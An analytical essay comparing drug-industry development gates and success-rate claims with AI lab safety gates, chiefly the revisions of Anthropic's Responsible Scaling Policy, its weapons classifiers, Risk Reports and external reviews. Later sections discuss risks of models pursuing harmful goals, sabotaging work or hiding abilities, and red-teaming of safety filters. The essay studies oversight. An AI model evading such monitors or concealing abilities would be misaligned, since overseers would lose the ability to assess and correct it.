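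A Harvard Business Review article gives a rule of thumb for when a separate early-stage unit makes sense. The early stage should cost a fiftieth to a fifth as much per project as the late stage. Between 20% and 40% of projects should reach the late stage, and 70% to 90% of those should reach the market. Drug development roughly fits these criteria. The article lists software among the industries where such a unit may only slow things down, because most projects in those industries work anyway.

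Frontier AI meets the cost condition, because a lab can train miniature models for a small fraction of the price of a full one. It does not obviously meet the others. Labs expect most of their large training runs to produce something useful, so a Chorus for AI would have little to do if it tested only whether the product will work. It would have more to do if it also tested whether the lab will be able to control the next model, or whether a new training method encourages deception. Even then, a miniature model can reveal only problems that appear at small scale, so the lab would be falsely reassured if a dangerous ability emerged only in the full-sized model.

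### When a cheap test stops a good drug

The usual argument for failing fast is about capacity as much as money. In *Torching the Haystack* (2012), Dennis and Clare Lendrem illustrated their "Quick-Kill" model of drug development with cost and risk data from drug companies. They found that failing fast shortens the expected time to market, reduces expected costs and raises productivity, because it frees resources for more promising molecules.

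Suppose one drug in ten is good, a team needs four years to discover that a drug is bad, and a good drug takes eight years to reach the market. Each approval then takes an average of 44 team-years, 36 of them spent on nine failures. Halving the time spent on successful drugs would reduce the total only to 40, while halving the time it takes to recognise failures would reduce it to 26.

McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger’s Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, argue that drug companies made the wrong choice in the 1990s when they concentrated on speeding up the few molecules that would reach the market. Development times halved, but productivity fell. Speeding up the successful drugs can even delay the first approval. This could happen, for example, if a company in a hurry begins expensive late-stage work before the early results are in, so that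 its failures tie up more people.

But the example assumes that the faster test makes no mistakes. If it also rejects half of the good drugs, a company rejects 19 drugs for each one approved, and the total rises from 26 team-years to 46, which is worse than the slow process it replaced. The Lendrems write of clearing out "failing or marginal products", but a marginal product may be a good drug that had an unlucky early trial.

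Burt and colleagues simulated this danger. They imagined 100 drugs entering Phase II, 25 of which work, and varied the trial's statistical power (the chance that a drug that works will pass) and its false-positive rate (the chance that a useless one will pass). They took 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate as typical of current Phase II trials, and assumed that each drug that finally succeeded would bring in $2.5 billion.

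| Phase II gate | Power | False-positive rate | Good drugs passing Phase II | Useless drugs passing Phase II | Good drugs passing Phase III | Phase III success rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50% | 5% | 12.5 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 62% | $18.6bn |
| More power | 80% | 5% | 20.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 68% | $28.5bn |
| Stricter | 50% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.8 | 10.1 | 76% | $16.2bn |
| More power, more lenient | 95% | 20% | 23.8 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 50% | $33.1bn |

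The typical gate stops half of the drugs that work. The stricter one has the highest Phase III success rate but is the least profitable, because it needs larger trials to keep its power at 50% and lets through no more of the drugs that work. The most profitable gate lets through so many useless drugs that half of all Phase III programmes fail. A company that judged its gates by Phase III success alone would therefore choose the least profitable gate over the most profitable one.

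The size of the advantage depends on the assumptions. If only 10% of the drugs entering Phase II work, the benefit of more power shrinks, and the typical design does better when each patient is expensive. Burt and colleagues also assume that a failed Phase II trial always ends a project, but companies sometimes persist after a weak result, as AstraZeneca eventually did with olaparib.

Stacy Lindborg, one of Paul's co-authors, had already worked on the same problem with other researchers. According to Burt and colleagues' summary, the best design in her analysis gives useless drugs a 15% to 35% chance of passing and good drugs a 5% to 15% chance of being lost. Burt and colleagues would pay for larger trials to reach those rates, whereas Lindborg's group would keep trials the same size and lower the bar for passing. Her group's analysis counted only development costs, not the sales a lost drug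 might have earned. That makes it a strong reply, because it shows that stopping good drugs is expensive even if patients and revenue are ignored. For each good drug it loses, the company has to start several more candidates to get its next launch.

*A portfolio-based approach to optimize proof-of-concept clinical trials* (Mallinckrodt, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2012) examined how to design these trials across a whole portfolio. Lindborg and Charles Persinger, another of Paul's co-authors, also worked on the paper. This work supports a more forgiving version of "fast fail" than the slogan suggests. A company should test the decisive question early and stop the drug if the answer is clearly bad, but if the answer is doubtful, it should let the drug through to a better test.

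By the early 2010s Lilly had adopted a wider set of rules, Timely Valued Medicines. Lilly worked on fewer candidates in fewer disease areas, demanded better evidence for its targets and matched drugs to particular groups of patients earlier. Roland and Baker report that its Phase III success rate reached 78% in 2014 to 2018 and average development time fell by two years. The share of drugs entering Phase I that win approval would be a better measure of the recovery, because it falls when a company discards good drugs along the way. The figures also don't show how much Chorus or the ideas in Paul's paper contributed.

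The case for a lenient early gate depends on a strict one later. In the simulation by Burt and colleagues, a useless drug that slips through Phase II almost always fails in Phase III, and only about one in 1,000 useless drugs gets past both. AI labs have no final test that is as reliable, and a dangerous model can do harm while the lab is still examining it. A lab can still be lenient when deciding whether a promising but unproven training method deserves another experiment in a well-isolated environment. It should be much stricter when the next stage would give the model access to real code, data or tools, because a mistaken approval could lead to harm as soon as that access begins.

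## Pfizer and the industry: whether success rates rose

Pfizer reports the largest recovery of the three companies. Between 2000 and 2010 it made three of the ten largest deals in the history of the drug industry, according to Mullard's introduction to an interview with Pfizer's chief scientist, Mikael Dolsten. Pfizer hoped that the last of these, the $68 billion purchase of Wyeth, would strengthen its weak pipeline before major patents expired. Yet its research productivity fell even more sharply than its competitors' in the early 2010s, according to *Reviving an R&D pipeline* (Dolsten, Fernando and colleagues, 2021). The expiring patents cost it more than $28 billion in revenue up to 2018.

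### The three pillars of survival

Like AstraZeneca, Pfizer looked back at its own failures, reviewing 44 programmes that had reached a decision in Phase II. Those decisions were made between 2005 and 2009, according to *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics*. *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues, 2012) reports that most of the failures came from a lack of efficacy, but that in 43% of cases the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the idea behind the drug. AstraZeneca's right-tissue question is meant to prevent the same problem.

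Morgan and colleagues used the term "three pillars of survival" for the evidence that would have settled the matter. The pillars are exposure, meaning that enough of the drug reaches the place where it should act; binding, meaning that it attaches to its target there; and activity, meaning that it changes what the target does.

*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) explains how a company could gather this evidence for a schizophrenia drug. Researchers cannot sample a patient's brain directly, so they measure the drug in spinal fluid and use a scan to check whether it binds to its target. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or tests of attention and memory, can show whether the drug is having an effect. Zhu advises teams to set, before the study begins, the smallest effect that would count as positive. This threshold makes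 the third pillar usable as a gate.

Ten of Pfizer's 44 programmes went on to Phase III. According to Zhu, eight of the ten were among the 14 programmes with evidence for all three pillars, and none were among the 12 with partial or no evidence. The other two were among the remaining 18 programmes. If the evidence made no difference, the chance that all eight successes in the first two groups would be among the 14 better-supported programmes is about 1 in 500.

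Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but there are others. Pfizer itself decided which drugs moved to Phase III, and managers were probably more willing to approve that move when they had seen good evidence of binding. As in AstraZeneca's review, the better-supported programmes may also have dealt with easier diseases. The pillars establish only that a drug does what its designers intended. The drug helps patients only if its target matters in their disease, and six of the 14 best-supported programmes never reached Phase III.

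Pfizer later also required signs of clinical activity, meaning early evidence in patients that a drug affects the disease. Fernando and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic*, credit this approach with better decisions, and also credit improvements in biology and in the types of drug Pfizer could make. Such evidence should predict the final result better than binding does, but it costs more because it requires a trial in people with the disease.

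Some of the same people were behind Pfizer's and AstraZeneca's reforms. Mene Pangalos and Paul Morgan, the pillars paper's first author, both moved from Pfizer to AstraZeneca, Morgan by 2015. Morgan's slides from a Brookings Institution meeting, published with Rogge's (2015) in *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*, present the pillars and the 5R framework as parts of one approach. The two companies' results are best read as two tests of much the same idea.

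### How Pfizer arrived at 21%

Pfizer's published success rates cover different parts of development. The 2021 paper focuses on Phase II, where success means moving on to Phase III. The 2022 paper covers the whole route from the first human trial to approval. Roland and Baker report that the success rate over that route rose from 2% to about 20% in ten years. Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* gives the rates for the separate phases.

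| Stage | Pfizer, through 2015 | Pfizer, through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| First human trial to approval | 5% | 21% |

The bottom row matches the product of the three rows above it: 48% × 15% × 70% is 5%, and 48% × 52% × 85% is 21%. Like AstraZeneca's 19%, the 21% is therefore a composite of recent pass rates for different drugs. CenterWatch's *Pfizer Reports Sharp Increase in Clinical Trials Success Rate* describes the 21% as the share of trials that met their endpoints, which is a different measure. Most of the gain comes from Phase II. If only that rate had changed, the composite would have reached 17%.

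The composite was 9% through 2019 and 21% through 2020. A drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, so the real prospects of a new Pfizer drug cannot have more than doubled in twelve months. The jump probably occurred because Pfizer averages over several years, and each update drops one year and adds another. Suppose eight of a company's drugs pass or fail Phase II each year, and the company averages over three years. Replacing a year in which one drug passed with a year in which six passed raises the average by 21 percentage points, even though the data for the other two years are unchanged.

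A company can also raise its Phase II pass rate by becoming more lenient. Roland and Baker respond that Phase III success did not suffer. But the drugs that finished Phase III between 2016 and 2020 had mostly left Phase II several years earlier, when Pfizer's pass rate was much lower. The drugs that passed Phase II at the higher rate were still in Phase III when Pfizer announced its 21% figure.

Later figures are a partial test of whether Pfizer's success rates rose. In *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed*, Pfizer reports a Phase II success rate of 60% at the end of 2021, against an industry median of 37%, and an overall success rate of 18% at the end of 2022. The overall rate was still far above where Pfizer began, but it had slipped even though Phase II had been improving. Either Phase I or Phase III got worse, or Phase II fell back during 2022.

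### A count from outside the companies

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted the active ingredients that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022, 2,092 in all. They then divided each company's first FDA approvals in those years by its number of ingredients, instead of multiplying phase rates. The companies had 274 approvals in total, and their success rates averaged 14.3%, ranging from 8% to 23%.

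The last column of the table gives the range of underlying success rates consistent with each company's count, at the 95% confidence level.

| Company | Active ingredients | First approvals | Share approved | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 129 | 17 | 13.2% | 8% to 20% |
| Pfizer | 234 | 27 | 11.5% | 8% to 16% |
| Eli Lilly | 108 | 12 | 11.1% | 6% to 18% |
| All 18 companies pooled | 2,092 | 274 | 13.1% | 12% to 15% |

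The pooled rate is lower than the 14.3% average because the average gives small and large companies equal weight. The top of the range is also doubtful. Schuhmacher and colleagues report a rate of 22.8% for Amgen, but their own counts of 13 approvals from 95 ingredients give 13.7%.

None of the three reformers stands out, but this method would have trouble detecting even a very successful reform. For example, a hypothetical company starts trials of 20 drugs a year until 2010, and 5% of them win approval nine years later. From 2011 it starts only ten a year, and 20% of those win approval, also after nine years. Between 2006 and 2022 it starts 220 drugs and wins 20 approvals, but 14 of those approvals are for drugs it started before the reform. Dividing approvals by starts gives a success rate of 9%. A rival that never reformed and always had a 10% success rate would score 10%, slightly higher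 than the company that quadrupled its success rate.

Drugs from the last several years of the study period count as attempts before they have had time to succeed. Schuhmacher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not correct for trials that overlapped the beginning or end of the period. When a company cuts its pipeline in half, as Pfizer did, the old system also accounts for a larger share of its approvals than of its attempts.

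The success rates also measure different things. AstraZeneca's rate, which rose from 4% to 19%, covers the stages from nominating a candidate, before any human trial, to the end of Phase III. Lilly's best-known figure covers only Phase III. Schuhmacher and colleagues count from Phase I to a drug's first approval and ignore later approvals for other diseases. AbbVie comes last in their ranking, at 8.1%, although it owned Humira, which won approval for 12 uses and earned nearly $200 billion. IQVIA advises companies against simply maximising the success rate from the start of research to the end.

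The outside count therefore neither confirms nor refutes the companies' claims, but it does rule out the stronger claim that the reformers outperformed their competitors over the whole period.

### What else could have raised the rates

Companies tend to reform after an unusually bad run, and a more ordinary run tends to follow whatever they do. This is called regression to the mean. If 18 companies each test 50 drugs, and every drug has a 10% chance of approval, about two of the companies will win two approvals or fewer by luck alone, a success rate of 4% at most. If those two then overhaul their research to no effect, their success rate should still rise to about 10%.

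Roland and Baker observe that large overhauls have typically begun when a company's productivity was at a historic low, so regression to the mean probably played a part here. It could explain a return to the average. It is a weaker explanation for why AstraZeneca and Pfizer ended up well above the industry on their own measures, although companies also choose when to publish and may be tempted to do so after a good year.

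Success rates at the reformed companies could also have risen because the whole industry improved. Wong and colleagues found that the success rate from Phase I to approval fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013, then rose. Rates in different disease areas moved together, which suggests a common cause. Wong and colleagues list more careful licensing, better patient selection and new cancer treatments as possible causes. They also warn that their data for 2015 are too optimistic, because some trials that would eventually fail had not yet done so. *The endless frontier?*, based on more than 50,000 projects from 1990 to 2017, also reports falling attrition in every clinical phase and quicker decisions to stop projects.

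In the comparison Pfizer published, the industry's success rate fell from 11% in 2015 to 8% through 2019, while Pfizer's rose from 5% to 9%. An industry-wide upturn may have helped for a few years, but it cannot be the main reason for Pfizer's gain.

A third possibility is that the companies moved to easier problems. At the end of 2010, Pfizer had 104 new molecules in trials across ten disease areas, mostly small-molecule drugs. Scrip's *A Slimmed-Down Pfizer Sets A New R&D Goal* (2020) reports that Pfizer later had 54, of more varied types, in five areas. It had also left neuroscience, which Fierce Biotech singles out as a field that lowers success rates.

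Zhu cites an industry study in which psychiatric drugs had a Phase II success rate of 24%, the lowest of 14 disease areas, compared with 31% overall. If a fifth of a company's drugs were in psychiatry and the rest succeeded 31% of the time, dropping psychiatry would raise its Phase II rate by between one and two percentage points. Pfizer's rate rose by 37 points, so leaving neuroscience can explain only a little of the increase, unless Pfizer's success rate in neuroscience was far below the industry's.

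More work on cancer could raise or lower the success rate. Wong and colleagues found that only 3.4% of cancer programmes got from Phase I to approval, compared with 20.9% of all others, so a company that shifts towards cancer should normally expect more failures. But cancer trials that used biomarkers to choose patients had a success rate of 10.7%, compared with 1.6% for those that did not. Both of these figures come from a method that generally gives lower rates. A move into cancer helps if the company can identify the patients likely to respond, which is one of the criteria at AstraZeneca's gates.

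Big companies also buy many of their successes. In *Investigating the origins of recent pharmaceutical innovation* (2023), Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues traced 138 drugs that the 20 largest companies brought to approval between 2015 and 2021. Outside organisations had invented 65% of them. Pfizer had invented three of its eight, AstraZeneca two of its 11 and Lilly four of its nine. A company that buys a drug after a good Phase II trial adds a probable success to its record but none of the seller's failures. Choosing good drugs to buy is a different skill from deciding when to stop developing one's own.

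Timing is another problem with AstraZeneca's early results, because most of the drugs in Phase III by 2016 had started under the old system. Wong and colleagues estimate that the median trial lasts 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 in Phase II and 3.8 in Phase III, so a drug that finished Phase III between 2012 and 2016 would typically have entered Phase I between about 2004 and 2008. Osimertinib moved much faster. AstraZeneca chose it as a candidate in 2012, gave it to a patient in 2013 and, according to Morgan's slides, planned to apply for approval by the middle of 2015.

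Pfizer's Phase II figure is more reliable on this point, because the drugs with Phase II results between 2018 and 2020 would typically have entered human trials from about 2013, after the turnaround effort began in 2010.

But Pfizer changed many things at once. Roland and Baker list a narrower range of diseases, less reliance on small molecules, more attention to the biology of targets, stricter rules for trying old drugs in new diseases, and better oversight of the portfolio. The rise in Phase II success from 15% to 52% is too large to be explained by the industry trend or the exit from neuroscience, so some of the reforms very probably worked. The stricter gates may have caused much of the rise, or they may have added little to what Pfizer gained from better targets.

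### The cost of an approval

The reforms came after a long decline in the productivity of drug research. Zhu reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years over six decades. At that pace, a billion dollars ends up producing little more than 1% as many new drugs as it did at the start. The number of new drugs a year stayed roughly level while spending kept growing. Zhu blames rising standards of proof, more cautious regulators, companies' habit of adding staff and complexity, and a shift towards designing drugs against single targets whose link to the disease was often weak.

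The decline then eased. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 large companies from 2001 to 2020. Together the companies won an average of 9.1 approvals a year in the first decade and 15.7 in the second. Their total spending also rose, from about $640 billion in the first decade to $900 billion in the second. By these figures, spending per new drug fell from roughly $7.0 billion to $5.7 billion.

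Other estimates cover fewer costs and shorter periods. Roland and Baker calculate that the median cost per approval at 14 companies fell from $4.0 billion in 2012–2016 to $3.1 billion in 2017–2021, though the cost rose at some of them. Whether drug development has become cheaper depends a good deal on the starting year. Deloitte (2021) put the average cost of bringing a drug to launch at $2.4 billion in 2020 and $2.0 billion in 2021, but only $1.3 billion in 2013.

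Success rates across the industry have not recovered in the same way. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, estimates from 2014 to 2023 data that 6.7% of drugs entering Phase I would reach approval. Earlier editions of the same analysis gave 10.4% for 2003 to 2011, 9.6% for 2006 to 2015 and 7.9% for 2011 to 2020. The method multiplies the success rates for each phase, which tends to give low figures but does not explain the decline. IQVIA's 2026 review found no change in the latest year.

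The success rates for each phase count against strict early gates more than the overall 6.7% does. More than 75% of drugs passed Phase I in 2006 to 2008, but fewer than 40% did in 2021 to 2023. Companies now enrol more patients in Phase I and look for early signs of efficacy, so they have more grounds to stop a drug there. If they were stopping the right drugs, the remaining ones should have done better in Phase II and Phase III, but success rates fell in those phases too.

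Chancellor offers several reasons unrelated to bad gates. Companies may have used up the easier targets, and more of them now work on cancer, where many similar drugs compete and a company may stop a sound one because others got there first. A falling success rate could even be healthy if it means companies are attempting harder diseases. Groenen similarly suggests in a letter that attrition has settled into an "economic equilibrium" shaped by fail-fast strategies, rising standards and harder biology. *Six decades of evidence*, which replies to the letter, points out that the sources Groenen cites do not measure how much such forces contribute.

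Either way, the industry has become much quicker to stop drugs in Phase I, but the drugs that continue have not succeeded more often overall. Pfizer's Phase I success rate was the same before and after its reform, and its gains came in Phase II. This fits the lesson from Lilly's figures that a stricter gate helps only when it is based on better evidence.

### How to isolate the effect of the gates

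In the cleanest test, several companies would agree on two sets of gate rules, randomly assign each new drug candidate to one set, and keep everything else the same, including budgets, disease areas and access to biomarkers. They would count approvals among all the candidates that entered, including those stopped at a gate, because otherwise a gate could look successful just by passing very few. They would also record total spending, since a gate that halves the cost without changing the number of approvals is still worth having.

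The companies in such a trial would need about 200 candidates under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. Pfizer, one of the two busiest companies in the 2025 count, tested 234 ingredients in 17 years. Once they had enough candidates, the companies would have to wait most of another decade for those candidates to be approved or fail.

A company could learn something sooner by running the new gate in the background. Reviewers would record the decision they would make on each project under the new gate, while the company kept using the old process for its real decisions. The company could later check how many projects that failed the new gate went on to succeed. It would not learn what would have happened to projects stopped under the old process, unless it also picked a few of those at random and continued them.

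Researchers could make a weaker comparison with existing data. They could group drugs by the year they entered Phase I, follow every group for the same number of years, and compare companies that reformed with similar ones that did not. They would need to adjust for disease area, type of drug and whether the company had bought the drug. This would avoid the mixed window that distorts the 2025 count and account for any industry-wide trend, but it could not separate the effect of the gates from the effects of other reforms a company made at the same time.

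AI labs could run the background version much faster, because problems with a model often appear within months of its first use. Reviewers who do not know how earlier models turned out could score them on the evidence available at the time, and the lab could compare the scores with the failures that followed. But a lab trains too few frontier models for a trial of 400, and it should never use a lottery to decide whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. It could use one to choose which small experiments with new training methods go ahead, if they run in isolation and a false go wastes only computing time.

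## Anthropic: a commitment to pause, and its replacement

Anthropic has the longest public record of self-imposed gates of any AI company. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other lab had a frontier safety policy, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. From the start, the policy included a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and had never paused under it.

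### How the first gates worked

The 2023 policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months. If a model reached a capability threshold, the company needed the next level of safeguards in place before it could continue. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the policy's central promise that Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures.

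Because a model keeps improving between tests, the tests were supposed to leave a margin for error of a factor of six in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some standard ways of drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

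Version 2.0, published that month, removed the sixfold margin and allowed six months between full assessments. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the new version also required the company to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, rather than rely on a fixed list of tests.

The promise to pause always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0 of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US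 government to regulate.

### May 2025: a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, its third safety level, for the first time. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

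In one of Anthropic's trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. A better plan does not show that a novice could carry it out. For every earlier model, Anthropic had ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold. It concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4, and that this uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards.

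Anthropic released the model with new protections. Classifiers screened conversations for help with these weapons, vetted users could apply for exemptions, and outsiders could earn rewards for finding ways around the filters. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. The company had published outline plans for many of these measures seven months earlier, which is partly why the gate led to added safeguards instead of a delay.

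The difference between "proven dangerous" and "not ruled out" matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model is known to be safe if it scores below 40 on some test, and dangerous if it scores above 80. A lab that waits for proof of danger would release models that score in between without safeguards, while a lab that must rule out danger would add safeguards to them. The second lab would also add filters to some harmless models, which would block legitimate questions about biology.

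Drug regulators treat doubt in a similar way. If a Phase III trial fails to show a benefit, the company normally cannot sell the drug, even though the trial has not proved it useless. A drug company can often settle an unclear result with a larger trial, but nobody can run the real experiment with biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, said nine months after the activation that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It had made a considerable effort to find out, including a well-funded randomised trial.

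A lab can therefore remain in doubt for a long time. In 2025, Anthropic could still sell its model despite the doubt because it was able to put the required safeguards in place. At the higher levels, the same doubt could have meant a long pause.

### What version 3.0 replaced

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in an affirmative case how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

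In May 2025, such doubt had been enough to trigger the safeguards. This time, Anthropic did not treat the threshold as crossed, though it did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also removed the promise to pause. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

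The gap between the two lists is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither outsiders, its own staff, nor the model will cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a major state. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, and better tests of its models and filters, but it does not promise that these will be enough.

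Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker commitments for future models and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards already in place.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, unless it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then at least match their precautions before it continues. Both commitments depend on knowing what happens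 inside rival companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

### Reports and goals in place of a stop

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover public models and the riskier internal ones, and Anthropic must explain in them whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a report is adequate. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

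Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that the expected harm from known faults is low. This resembles a safety case, but Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that risk is high without being obliged to stop.

Anthropic must get an external review of a report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 it has also had to arrange a review whenever the Trust requests one. METR reviewed parts of the August report before Anthropic declared the research threshold crossed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR researchers,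 is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR later got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusion.

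The third addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic grades in public but does not treat as binding. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was specific enough for a reader to tell whether it had been met, but a company that chooses and grades its own goals has a reason to prefer ones it expects to meet.

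### The dispute over the dropped promise

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after the company made the original promise. He argues that the policy assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models, which the company never found. The old policy also implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models against state-backed attackers. He thought it could do so in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thinks some competitors would see such a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

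He also believes the promise distorted safety work. Because declaring a threshold crossed could halt the company, staff were under pressure to find reasons a model was still below it. They also had to plan for standards they could not meet instead of planning feasible improvements. He thinks the policy worked best when its demands were ambitious but achievable. For example, he doubts that Anthropic would have made the weapons filters as strong without a rule, because they required cooperation from many teams with other priorities.

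His most persuasive point is about pressure, because the drug companies had the same problem. AstraZeneca's teams found favourable answers when their standing depended on moving molecules forward. AstraZeneca responded by changing what it rewarded, and kept the option of stopping a project. Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of an unfavourable answer, which may make its staff more candid but leaves them with less to enforce.

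Some critics accept much of this and still object. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he complained that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that Anthropic benefited from this impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that the company used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, agreed that the early policy text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and called this poor judgement.

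Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he objects that public anger is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so a company that treats the anger as a reason to make fewer promises removes the only thing that made such promises useful. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed line, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm.

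The timing of earlier revisions supports the charge that Anthropic could change its gates as it approached them. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended the first policy in an online exchange by saying that the company had to define the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached that level. In March 2025, less than two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped the requirement to define the next level's tests. On 14 May, eight days before the activation, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

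Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. For the second, it said that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from a few employees who might steal a model. The argument is reasonable, and a company should correct a badly designed test. But when a company changes a test just before it applies, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change is a correction or a retreat. Drug companies are as free as Anthropic to rewrite their internal gates, but they must also pass the FDA's, which they do not control.

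Williams and Freund initially viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also warn that other labs may copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports and goals. Their argument justifies withdrawing an empty promise, but the policy still lacks a dependable way to stop development.

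### Claude Mythos: a go with limits

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally. Anthropic later restricted the model to a few partners because of its skill at exploiting software flaws. The policy did not require this restriction, partly because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions had listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and that version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation.

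The choice of partners resembles AstraZeneca's question about the right patient, because the model is more useful and less dangerous when its users can repair the flaws it finds. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it went from limiting who could use the model to limiting what most people could do with it.

Releasing a model to partners first gives the lab time to build filters while trusted users benefit. But the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it also had no written condition for widening access. Mowshowitz had written in April that he placed more hope in a lab taking a stand at the time than in its promises to take one later, and the Mythos restriction fits that view.

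### The threshold for automated research

Versions 3.1 to 3.4 kept the structure of version 3.0. The April and May revisions stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, gave the Trust more say over external review, and redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were guaranteed access to completely unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4, released that month, reduced the guarantee to at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from the public version. Anthropic listed 3.4 as the current version on 2 December.

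The threshold for automated AI research changed the most.

| Version | When a threshold for automated research counts as crossed |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025, lower level | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.1, March 2025, upper level | A model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018 to 2024 AI progress into one |
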